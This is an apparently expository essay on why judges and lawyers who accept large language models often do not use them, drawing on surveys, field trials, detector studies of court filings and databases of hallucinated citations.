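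Question 1 identifies people who had no occasion to use the tool. Someone who summarised nothing in November should not be counted as choosing not to use it. Researchers can use Question 2 to measure any use, by counting everyone who answers at least 1, or regular use, by counting only those who answer at least 4. Question 2 names the product, so respondents don't have to decide what counts as AI. To cover Westlaw's AI, researchers would repeat the questions with that name.

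The length of the period a survey question covers is a compromise between two kinds of error. Kalton and Schuman explain that people forget more events over a long period, while over a short one they tend to include events that happened before it began. The best length depends on how memorable the event is, and summarising a document is not very memorable. A diary would be more accurate, but fewer busy judges would agree to keep one.

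Question 3 mentions both sides, so respondents have no statement to agree with, and it offers "no opinion", so they aren't forced to choose. The task involves only public files, which removes the confidentiality of client documents as a common reason to answer "it depends". But "acceptable" is a lower bar than "should", since a lawyer may find ChatGPT acceptable and see no need for it. Researchers who want to compare their results with the Thomson Reuters series would have to add its "should" question. They should also ask a random half of respondents question 3 before question 2, in case people who have just reported using ChatGPT feel they have to defend it.

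Question 4 separates a ban from the absence of a rule, which the yes-or-no answers in the 2025 state-court survey did not. Suppose 200 people reply and 150 of them summarised at least one document. Their answers to questions 2 and 3 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Used ChatGPT | Did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Unacceptable | 12 | 33 | 45 |
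| No opinion | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 85 | 150 |

Here 60% accepted the tool for this task and 43% used it, a gap of 17 points. But 42 people (28%) accepted it without using it, and 12 used it although they thought it unacceptable. If 24 of the 42 also answered that the rules forbade it, a ban could explain why those 24 didn't use it, but the other 18 would have had some other reason.

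## Why do people who accept the tools not use them?

Part of the gap between acceptance and use disappears when both are measured for the same people. At law firms in autumn 2025, the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 21 when use was defined as respondents' own use of public chatbots. This doesn't explain why someone who thinks an LLM would help with a task still does it without one.

The Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 report lists unreliable output, generic output and the need for human oversight as the main reasons against using generative AI. Those reasons came from people who thought AI should not be applied to their work, so they don't explain why others accept the tools but don't use them.

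Even people who accept LLMs but don't use them may not know why, or may prefer to give a respectable reason. They may say they need training, for example, when they never got round to trying the tools. To show that lack of training keeps people from using LLMs, researchers have to train some people chosen at random and compare their later use with that of people who weren't trained. Few studies have done this with judges or lawyers.

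### What the theories predict

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, predicts that people who believe a system is useful for their job and easy to use will intend to use it, and that this intention will lead to use. Its best-known successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT, 2003), adds the opinions of people who matter to the user, such as a senior partner, and "facilitating conditions", such as a licence or a helpdesk. In UTAUT these conditions affect use directly, so a person can fully intend to use a tool and still be unable to. Anna Reid, the invented associate, intends to use an LLM tool but can't until her firm buys one.

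Studies that apply these models to lawyers and judges have mostly measured whether people intend to use a tool, which takes one question, rather than whether they use it, which takes a second survey or a usage log. *Judging AI*, a dissertation, randomly assigned judges to read a message that presented AI as enhancing their professional role, one that stressed efficiency, or a neutral one. It measured trust, perceived usefulness, ease of use and intention to adopt, so even a large effect would not show that any judge later used an AI tool.

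Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and action for decades, mostly in health. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews how large it is and what stops people from doing what they intend. *Implementation Intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) cites an earlier review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while 7% of those who intended not to act did so anyway.

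Those figures are correlations, but experiments give a similar result. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

Health behaviour is only a rough guide to the use of office software, because employers can forbid software but rarely forbid exercise. Acceptance is also a weaker commitment than intention, since a judge may say that courts should use LLMs without planning to use one. People who accept the tools may therefore never form an intention to use them, or may form one and not act on it.

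### Danish workers and ChatGPT

The best evidence on where people stop between accepting the tools and using them comes from Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey of people in 11 occupations whose tasks ChatGPT could speed up, including legal professionals. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers invited 100,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 18,000 gave complete and valid answers.

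The researchers checked for non-response bias more thoroughly than any survey of lawyers has. Government registers showed that respondents resembled the wider population of these workers in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth. They also offered a larger prize to a random part of the sample, which drew in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. These people's answers did not differ systematically from those of other respondents.

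Each worker assessed six tasks typical of their occupation. The survey asked whether ChatGPT could halve the time the worker needed for each task without lowering the quality, and whether the worker planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. A second survey two weeks later asked whether they had. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), gives the averages for workers who received no extra information:

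| | Share of all tasks, per cent |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT could halve my time | 31 |
| I plan to use it in the next two weeks | 10 |
| I used it (two weeks later) | 8 |

Nearly nine tenths of the drop comes before workers have formed an intention to use the tools. The last row covers only about a third of the original respondents, who may have been more conscientious than the others, but that could hardly change the pattern. Most of the psychological research is about people failing to act on their intentions, which explains only a small part of the drop.

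Some of the drop reflects tasks that workers did not expect to do, rather than reluctance to use the tool. Of the tasks for which they expected a large time saving, they planned to use ChatGPT for about 23% and did not expect to do roughly another 21% in those two weeks. They expected to do the rest, a little over half, without ChatGPT, even though they believed it would halve the time.

When asked why they did not plan to use ChatGPT, 42% of the workers concerned said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 9% were afraid of losing their job to it or becoming dependent on it. The reasons varied greatly by occupation. The first column of this table is a percentage of the tasks that workers expected to do and thought ChatGPT could halve. The other columns show how often they gave each reason, and they could give several.

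| | No plan to use it | Employer restricts it | Data confidentiality | Need training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | 67 | 50 | 41 | 34 |
| Financial advisers | 82 | 55 | 22 | 38 |
| Software developers | 37 | 48 | 31 | 26 |
| Teachers | 59 | 6 | 21 | 64 |

Legal professionals named confidentiality more often than people in any other occupation. They planned to use the tools for 33% of the tasks in their row, and employer restrictions played a part in half of the rest, or about a third of all the tasks. If lifting the restrictions had been enough to change the plan for every one of those tasks, planned use would have doubled to about 67%. The real effect would have been smaller, because many people who named restrictions also named other obstacles.

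### Does better information help?

In an experiment, Humlum and Vestergaard showed a random group of workers how experts rated the time savings for the same six tasks, with a short explanation of each rating. This closed about 15% of the gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts', and much of the change remained two weeks later. But the workers' intentions to use ChatGPT barely changed, and their use did not measurably change.

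They conclude that training needs, restrictions or other obstacles stop workers from acting on what they believe. That is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it changed beliefs so little. They estimate that convincing a worker about one more task out of six lowered the chance of using ChatGPT in the following two weeks by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The data are therefore consistent with an increase of 6 or 7 points, which would be large given that only 22% of the comparison group used ChatGPT in that period. Beliefs may still matter, even though the experiment shows that a page of expert ratings is not enough to change habits.

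The survey also dates from 2023, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. In their next study, *Large Language Models*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that most employers in these occupations by then encouraged chatbots, and that use was higher where employers did so. They estimate that users saved an average of 3% of their working time. Halving the time for 31% of one's tasks would save about 15%, if all tasks took equally long. Part of the difference arises because users apply the tools to only some of those tasks, but some of the people who didn't bother with them in 2023 may have judged the benefit correctly.

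### Permission without training

Court rules can stop people from using tools they are willing to use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the interim AI policy of New York's state courts, which covers every judge and employee. The courts' technology division must approve each tool, and under the policy general-purpose tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research. A New York judge who thinks ChatGPT is good at research therefore has a reason not to use it for that. Even an approved tool can leave doubt, because approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

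Writers sometimes blame restrictive policies without testing that explanation. ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025), a sponsored article, attributes slow growth in AI use partly to such policies at law firms. It reports that use by firms fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in 2024, but the share of respondents who were unsure rose from 10% to 15%, which could account for the whole fall. Firms with 51 or more lawyers reported higher adoption (39%), although large firms are probably the most likely to have a written AI policy.

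A trial in Pakistan examined judges' use of a chatbot when lack of permission was not an obstacle. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

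| | JudgeGPT and a course on using it | JudgeGPT and a general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge by week 40 | nearly 60 | about 20 | no access |
| Prompts per judge by week 40 | more than 200 | fewer than 50 | no access |

These figures come from the system's own logs, so they do not depend on what judges remember or admit. Judges in the second group had a free tool built for their work, and the judicial academy that trains them had given it to them. They still logged in only about once every two weeks. Training in the tool itself roughly tripled that. (A statistical model in the paper puts the difference higher, at 56 extra logins against 10.)

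Acceptance can explain little of this difference. Three months after the courses, judges without JudgeGPT already scored 3.5 out of 4 on support for using such assistants in their work, which left little room for the score to rise. Access to the tool raised the score by about 0.2, a far smaller change than the change in use.

The trial is a limited guide to other courts. The judges had enrolled in a course, so they were probably keener than average, although about half of Pakistan's trial judges took part. Some early logins were for homework. The organisers also promised a trip to a symposium in Zurich to the most engaged 1% of participants in every group. None of this explains why the difference between the two groups with access kept growing long after the three-week course ended. But only about a quarter of the judges knew LLMs such as ChatGPT before the trial, so training may do less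 for American lawyers who have used chatbots for years.

A smaller trial with American legal aid staff, who serve people who can't afford a lawyer, suggests the same. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people paid AI tools for one or two months. A random subset also got "concierge" support, meaning examples from colleagues, office hours and individual help. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, 88% of those with support reported positive effects from the tools, compared with 62% of the others. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the 26-point difference is unlikely to be chance. But these are participants' opinions, and weeks of friendly help may have made some of them more generous.

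Training and use are also correlated among American federal judges. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, only 17% of district judges had attended AI training from the court administration, compared with 37% of bankruptcy judges and 40% of magistrate judges. District judges also had the lowest rate of weekly use of the three groups. Judges who like AI are more likely to attend training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that training increases use. The Pakistani trial makes it more plausible that training explains some of the difference.

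It is less clear what people mean by "training". ChatGPT requires no technical skill, and Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some workers who asked for training were just reluctant to try it. Workers who had used ChatGPT before were 28% less likely to cite a need for training. The survey also offered participants an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their own job. In the group that saw no expert ratings, 55% signed up for the sheet and 18% opened it.

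### The time it takes to check

Suppose a judge needs an hour to find and read ten relevant cases. An LLM lists ten cases in two minutes, but the judge needs six minutes to check each one. The whole job now takes 62 minutes, so the LLM saves no time. If the same judge asks the LLM to shorten a letter, checking the result takes a minute. Someone can therefore believe that LLMs can do legal research, approve of others using them for it, and sensibly continue to do their own research without one.

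Experience can make checking seem even more necessary. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases it cited, 10 were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was. Some of the early-adopter judges interviewed by the National Center for State Courts also avoided AI for research because of the time checking took.

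This explanation fits those judges well, but not the Danish gap. The Danish survey asked whether ChatGPT could halve the time for a task at the same quality, so a worker who expected long checking should have answered no. Workers did name concerns about correctness as a main reason they would gain less than the average person in their job. The two thirds of tasks for which Danish legal professionals expected to halve their time, but had no plan to use ChatGPT, should therefore already allow for checking, though some respondents may have forgotten about it when they answered.

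In Pakistan, judges who took a course on JudgeGPT used it relatively more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions. The training appears to have steered them towards work that is easy to check, which may be one reason they kept using it.

The trial's productivity results are not believable enough to settle whether checking cancels out the benefit. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district in which about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and the course resolved 6.3% more cases a year. If the other judges' output did not change, each trained judge must have resolved about 30% more cases while logging in an average of once or twice a week. That increase seems far too large. The estimate also compares districts over a single year after the first courses, so something else that happened in those districts may have contributed.

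### Confidentiality and the fear of mistakes

A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company. Professional rules require lawyers to protect such information, so a worried lawyer may decide that saving half an hour isn't worth the risk. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think Of AI* (2025) reports that lawyers were still concerned about confidentiality and legal ethics even as the share using generative AI rose from 35% to 54% in a year.

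If confidentiality were the main obstacle, people should use LLMs much less for client documents than for research, which they can do without naming anyone. In the Thomson Reuters figures, research and document review are almost equally common among legal professionals who use generative AI. Among federal judges, research is about twice as common as document review. Confidentiality could explain the judges' preference for research, but so could their most popular tool, Westlaw's, which is built for research. The Thomson Reuters figures leave out anyone who avoids generative AI entirely because of confidentiality.

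Less evidence exists on whether fear of sanctions or embarrassment keeps people from using the tools, partly because surveys rarely offer it as an answer. The Danish survey, for example, did not include it in its list of reasons. The nearest thing to an experiment on this question is the Czech study of documents labelled as AI-written. Lawyers who expect such documents to be rated lower may avoid LLMs or use them without disclosing it, so fear may reduce reported use more than actual use.

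### What clients say and how they pay

In the 2026 Thomson Reuters report, 40% of respondents at law and tax firms had received conflicting instructions from clients about using AI. Each instruction covers only that client's work, so the conflict could explain why a lawyer uses the tools less often, but not why a lawyer with several clients never uses them.

The 40% also doesn't measure how much work is affected. It would include a firm with one client that forbids AI, one that demands it and two hundred that have never mentioned it. Clients usually don't mention AI. About two thirds of company respondents thought their outside firms should use it, but fewer than 20% required it in their guidelines or requests for proposals. A lawyer who hears nothing may reasonably be cautious and assume the client has not agreed.

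Hourly billing gives firms another reason not to use LLMs. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour earns $3,000 for a memo that takes ten hours. If an LLM cuts the work to four hours, including checking, the fee falls to $1,200. The lawyer loses $1,800 unless other paying work fills the six hours, or the firm raises its rate or charges a fixed price. In Thomson Reuters' *GenAI report executive summary for legal professionals*, 53% of law firms expected their rates to stay the same. One American company's chief legal officer told the Thomson Reuters Institute that firms cite quality as their reason for not using AI, and added, "I think they are threatened by it."

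If hourly billing discourages lawyers from using LLMs, those who don't bill by the hour should use them more. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that legal aid lawyers, whose clients pay nothing, do use them more. But the survey covered only 112 people, and Everlaw, which ran it, sells legal software. Legal aid offices also have more cases than they can handle, which gives them another strong reason to try anything that saves time.

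Company legal departments are a better comparison, because they do similar work to law firms but do not bill for it. They were behind law firms in organisational use in early 2025 and moved ahead only by the autumn. If hourly billing strongly discouraged use, they should have been ahead from the start. Judges have no hours to bill either, yet most of the federal judges who replied did not use AI weekly. Billing may slow adoption at some firms, but most of the gap would probably exist without it.

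### Habit and delay

Danish workers who had used ChatGPT before believed it could halve the time they spent on 33% of their tasks, and those who had never used it believed this of 31%. Yet for the tasks where they expected this saving, previous users planned to use it 36% of the time and the others 3% of the time. Habit is an obvious explanation, but the comparison does not prove it, because an employer's ban would also keep the same people from using ChatGPT before and after the survey.

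Building an LLM into software people already use can help overcome the habit of working without one. A law firm executive told Law360 that more lawyers had started using generative AI because of training and because it had been added to familiar legal tools. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the popularity of Westlaw's AI among federal judges.

Psychologists have another remedy, the implementation intention, a plan that ties an action to a definite moment. A judge who intends to use the approved tool more might write, "When new motion papers arrive, I will use the approved tool to summarize them before I open them." A court could test this cheaply by asking a random half of its judges to write such a plan and comparing the two groups' usage logs a month later. Such plans would help only people who already intend to use the tool, and the Danish figures suggest that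 these people are a minority of those who think it useful.

In *Government Legal Department Report*, Brunette (2025) names budgets and the approval process as the biggest barriers to new technology in American courts and government law offices. Public bodies tend to sign long contracts with the cheapest bidder, which makes it hard to add a new tool mid-contract. They also have reason to be careful. A cyberattack in October 2023 took the courts in all but one Kansas county offline, and clearing the backlog of paper filings took seven months.

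A heavy workload may slow a court's adoption of generative AI. LawSites' *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) finds it paradoxical that state courts were slow to adopt the technology although 68% of them were short of staff. The shortage may partly explain the delay, because somebody has to choose the tool, write the rules and teach the staff, and 48% of the people surveyed already lacked time for their work.

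Delay does not fully explain why courts don't use the tools. In the survey that Brunette describes, more than half of respondents said that their organisation had no plans to use generative AI, and 36% described their organisation's attitude as pessimistic or "apocalyptic". Delay is a better explanation at law firms and in company legal departments, because use there has risen much faster than support.

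## Does reported use match actual use?

Some people who accept LLMs but say they don't use them may actually use them. Law clerks, for example, can have strong reasons not to disclose their use. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues that anyone caught using AI in chambers would probably lose their job. Another called citing an invented case a firing offence, and a third said they would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion that contained one.

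Disapproval from colleagues could have the same effect. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could destroy other people's earnings, and some did so to punish LLM users. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists factors that may influence whether writers disclose AI use, including the chance that readers will notice, the penalty for hiding it and how many others disclose theirs. Penalties don't always work, because some writers hide their use when they think nobody can detect it. A lawyer who researches with ChatGPT and then writes the brief alone has little reason to expect detection.

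Some people use AI without noticing. In 2026 an English prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone who thinks of this as ordinary searching would say no if asked whether they had used AI.

Reports can also be too high. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions a Law360 survey in which the share of summer associates who reported using AI at work rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026. Summer associates are law students who usually hope for a job at the firm, so some may have given the answer they thought the firm wanted. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas says people may over-report their use where employers want them to use AI. The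 rise could still be entirely real.

### Asking about other people

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, according to *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026). To find out whether social desirability bias could be the reason, the researchers tested whether students hide their AI use. They asked 338 university students about their own use and that of their peers. This method, called indirect questioning, assumes that people are more candid about others because they have nothing to confess.

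Students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, puts the gap at 30 points. Alex Kale, one of the researchers, thinks students are ashamed and don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work.

The 30-point gap could arise even if nobody lied, however. Suppose half of all students use AI and every student truthfully reports whether they do. If they guess on average that 80% of their peers use it, the gap is still 30 points. Students may well guess too high, because they notice classmates who have ChatGPT open and not those who don't. Reported use is 30 points too low if their guesses are right, and the shortfall is smaller if their guesses are too high.

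Indirect questioning works only if people know what the others do, and judges may not know whether their clerks use AI. In the Northwestern survey, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work, and only slightly fewer, 45%, said the others in their chambers did not. But the question about others had no "I don't know" option, so judges who didn't know had to guess or choose "other" and explain, as a few did.

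The small difference is suspicious for another reason. The question about chambers covers everyone who works there, so one user is enough for a yes. If a judge had three staff, each as likely to use AI as the judges (49%) and independent of one another, 87% of chambers would have at least one user. Judges reported use in about 55% of chambers. Staff in the same chambers follow the same rules and pick up each other's habits, so the true figure should be below 87%, but it could still be well above 55%.

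### List experiments

A list experiment avoids both problems, because people report on themselves without revealing their answer. In a hypothetical survey of 400 lawyers, half would see four harmless statements, such as "I speak a second language" and "I was in court this week", and say only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth: "I have used ChatGPT on a client's matter although my firm forbids it."

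Suppose the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.1. The difference of 0.2 gives an estimate that 20% of these lawyers broke the rule. A lawyer who answers "two" has admitted nothing, since any two statements could be the true ones. (A lawyer who answers "five" has admitted everything, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.)

This method is less precise than a direct question. If the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 20 percentage points, so the estimate is 20% plus or minus 20 points. Asking all 400 people directly would give a margin of about 4 points, but the resulting figure may be false.

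None of the surveys behind the best-known figures for judges and lawyers used this method. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used it to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. Sehgal and colleagues found a difference of only 3 points between the direct question and the list among online workers.

There are too few federal judges for a list experiment to give a precise result. Even if all 1,738 took part, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. New Jersey's court survey, which included more than 6,400 lawyers, could have run a list experiment with a margin of about 5 points. But Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for reducing social desirability bias can fail by confusing people or by making the question seem more sensitive. In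 a list experiment, for example, a lawyer may wonder why a court is asking about an unrelated topic such as second languages.

### AI-written text in court filings

Researchers can also check court filings for AI-written text. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly sampled 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, from an archive of American federal court records. They tested the complaints with Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 as AI-written. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports later rates of 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

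These rates are consistent with a sample of 200 complaints a year. If so, the 18% represents only 36 complaints and has a margin of error of about 5 points, but the rise is still far too steep to be due to chance.

A detector makes two kinds of error, and the test on older complaints measures only one of them. If e is the share of human texts that the program wrongly flags, s the share of AI texts that it catches, and f the share of all texts that it flags, then the true share of AI texts is:

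p = (f − e) / (s − e)

The false alarm rate, e, is 1/800, or 0.125%, and the share of texts flagged, f, is 18%. If the program caught every AI text, the actual share of AI texts, p, would be 17.9%. If it caught only 60%, because many people edit what ChatGPT gives them, p would be 30%. False alarms may also have become more common since 2022, as people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it. That would make the 18% too high, but missed texts are probably the larger error.

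Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, uses a method that anyone can inspect to estimate AI use in 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed from 2018 to 2025 in civil rights and other statutory cases. The study scores each complaint on three features that researchers have linked to AI text: more even sentence lengths, more of the words that LLMs overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of high scores before its release from the share afterwards. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints and 4.3 for those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

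The result depends on the cut-off for a high score, with a looser one giving 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%. The subtraction also assumes that only AI changed how these complaints read, but the people filing them changed too. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards, and newcomers may write differently whether or not they use an LLM. Cohen-Sasson supports the measure by showing that the share of flagged complaints closely followed the number of weekly ChatGPT users over 11 quarters, but almost anything that grew steadily in those years would also have followed the number of users.

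The rise in self-representation is also not a measure of AI use. The Decoder reports that filings by people without lawyers in the federal district of Vermont went from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, nearly all of them petitions against the immigration agency. People could have written these petitions from a shared template without using an LLM.

Both studies examine complaints, so neither estimates how much judges use AI. Researchers could run a detector on judges' opinions, but it would miss most of the use that judges report. In the Northwestern survey, 30% of judges reported using AI for legal research, which leaves no trace in the wording, and about 2% reported using it to draft orders and opinions.

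### Counting invented citations

The most quoted evidence of hidden use is a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, which the French researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models.

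Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (29 December 2025) gave the total as about 712. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as these totals suggest, Charlotin has since found more than 230 cases from before 2026, raising the number known by about a third. The newest quarters are probably the least complete. At its current pace, the last quarter of 2026 would end at about 200 cases, and late additions would have to nearly double that to match even the third quarter. A real decline is likely, but its size is uncertain.

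Charlotin's database includes cases where a court found, or implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some where AI use was only alleged. Courts often infer AI use from the invented citation alone. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 42 list the AI tool as "implied" and four name a product. Three of them name legal-specific tools from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. People without lawyers account for 28 of the 50 entries and lawyers for 18. Three entries concern a judge, tribunal or arbitrator.

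Counts of AI problems in court depend on which cases are included. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of these, which involved no fake precedent, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn interview transcripts into a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

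No such count can be converted into a rate of use, because a case enters it only after a series of events. Somebody uses an LLM, it invents something, the user doesn't catch it, an opponent or judge does, the court writes about it, and the researcher finds the decision. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American opinions about AI, acknowledges the same limit: opinions cover only disputes that get as far as a written decision. Two invented situations show the problem:

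| | Low use | High use |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Written with an LLM | 10% | 80% |
| Of those, with an invented citation | 5% | 1% |
| Of those, noticed and written up | 40% | 25% |
| Cases in the database | 200 | 200 |

Use is eight times as high in the second situation, but the count is the same. The actual figures for 2026 may be an example of this, since the number of cases fell in a year when use very probably rose. Complaints flagged by Cohen-Sasson's method have a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for other complaints, so a change in how people write with AI could raise or lower the count even if the number of users stayed the same.

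### What AI companies could show

The companies that run the tools have the best records of use, but their public figures are too general to show how much judges use the tools. The number of weekly ChatGPT users, which Cohen-Sasson used as a check, covers people of every occupation. OpenAI may not know which users are judges, because a judge can use a personal account on a phone.

Matching logs to known people works much better. Sehgal and colleagues did this with online workers who agreed to share their ChatGPT histories, and the Pakistani court trial recorded every login to JudgeGPT. A court that supplies Copilot to its judges could publish usage totals without naming anyone, though these would leave out judges who use other tools.

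### Two court orders from the summer of 2025

One kind of evidence shows who used which tool. On 6 October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to two federal judges about orders they had withdrawn because of errors. Grassley (2025), the letter to Judge Julien Neals, lists problems that defence lawyers had found in an opinion in a securities case: statements that the defendants denied making, quotations that were not in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025), the letters from Judge Neals and Judge Henry Wingate, explain what happened.

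| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the order | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Purpose | Legal research | Drafting from public case documents |
| Chambers rule for staff | A ban, given by word of mouth | None mentioned |
| Change afterwards | The ban is in writing | A second clerk reviews every draft |

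The intern is a clear case of undisclosed use. Neals writes that the intern used AI without authorisation, did not disclose it, and broke both the ban in chambers and the law school's policy. The clerk's case is less clear, because Wingate doesn't say in his letter whether he knew about the use or whether the clerk had permission. Both orders predate the federal courts' interim guidance of 31 July 2025, which allows staff to use and experiment with AI and asks them to consider whether to disclose it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

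Both judges say that an early draft went onto the public record by mistake, without the usual review and citation check. If the review had caught the errors, probably nobody would have known that the intern had used ChatGPT against the rules. A survey in June 2025 would have missed it too, because Neals would presumably have said no if asked whether his staff used AI.

These two cases don't show how common such use is. The Administrative Office says it knows of incidents in parties' filings only anecdotally and does not track them nationally. A ban on generative AI is also hard to interpret, because a chambers that has one can still use some form of AI every day. In his letter, Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using common research tools, where AI functions are now "unavoidable", and both judges mention that their citation checker contains AI.

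### Does use now exceed acceptance?

If enough people hide their use, more people could be using large language models than accept their use, even where surveys show the opposite. How many would have to hide it depends on the group.

Among federal judges, 43.5% are optimistic about AI and 22% report using it weekly, a gap of about 21 points. Actual weekly use would exceed optimism only if more than a quarter of the judges who reported less frequent use, or none, were in fact weekly users. The two available estimates of under-reporting are 3 points among online workers, from the list experiment, and at most about 30 points among the students. Judges are probably closer to the online workers, because they set the rules in their own chambers and don't have to worry about a teacher's reaction. It is therefore possible, but unlikely, that more judges use AI weekly than are optimistic about it.

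At law firms, much less hidden use would be enough to close the gap between support and reported use. In autumn 2025, 62% of respondents supported generative AI and 55% said they used public chatbots themselves. If one in six of those who reported no such use were hiding it, the 7-point gap would disappear, even without counting other tools.

The answers about acceptance may be wrong as well. A lawyer who hides using ChatGPT may also say that lawyers shouldn't use it, to be consistent or to be safe. The answers would then understate both use and approval, and correcting both could leave the gap between them unchanged.

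There is stronger evidence that people use AI tools without approval, both in courts, where some staff use chatbots the court hasn't adopted, and elsewhere. In 2026, 34% of professionals told Thomson Reuters that they used unapproved AI tools. They had little reason to make this up, so the true share is probably at least that high, although some of them may work where nobody has approved or banned any tools.

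Law clerks know the most about hidden use in federal chambers, but the Northwestern survey asked only judges. Former clerks could answer with much less risk.
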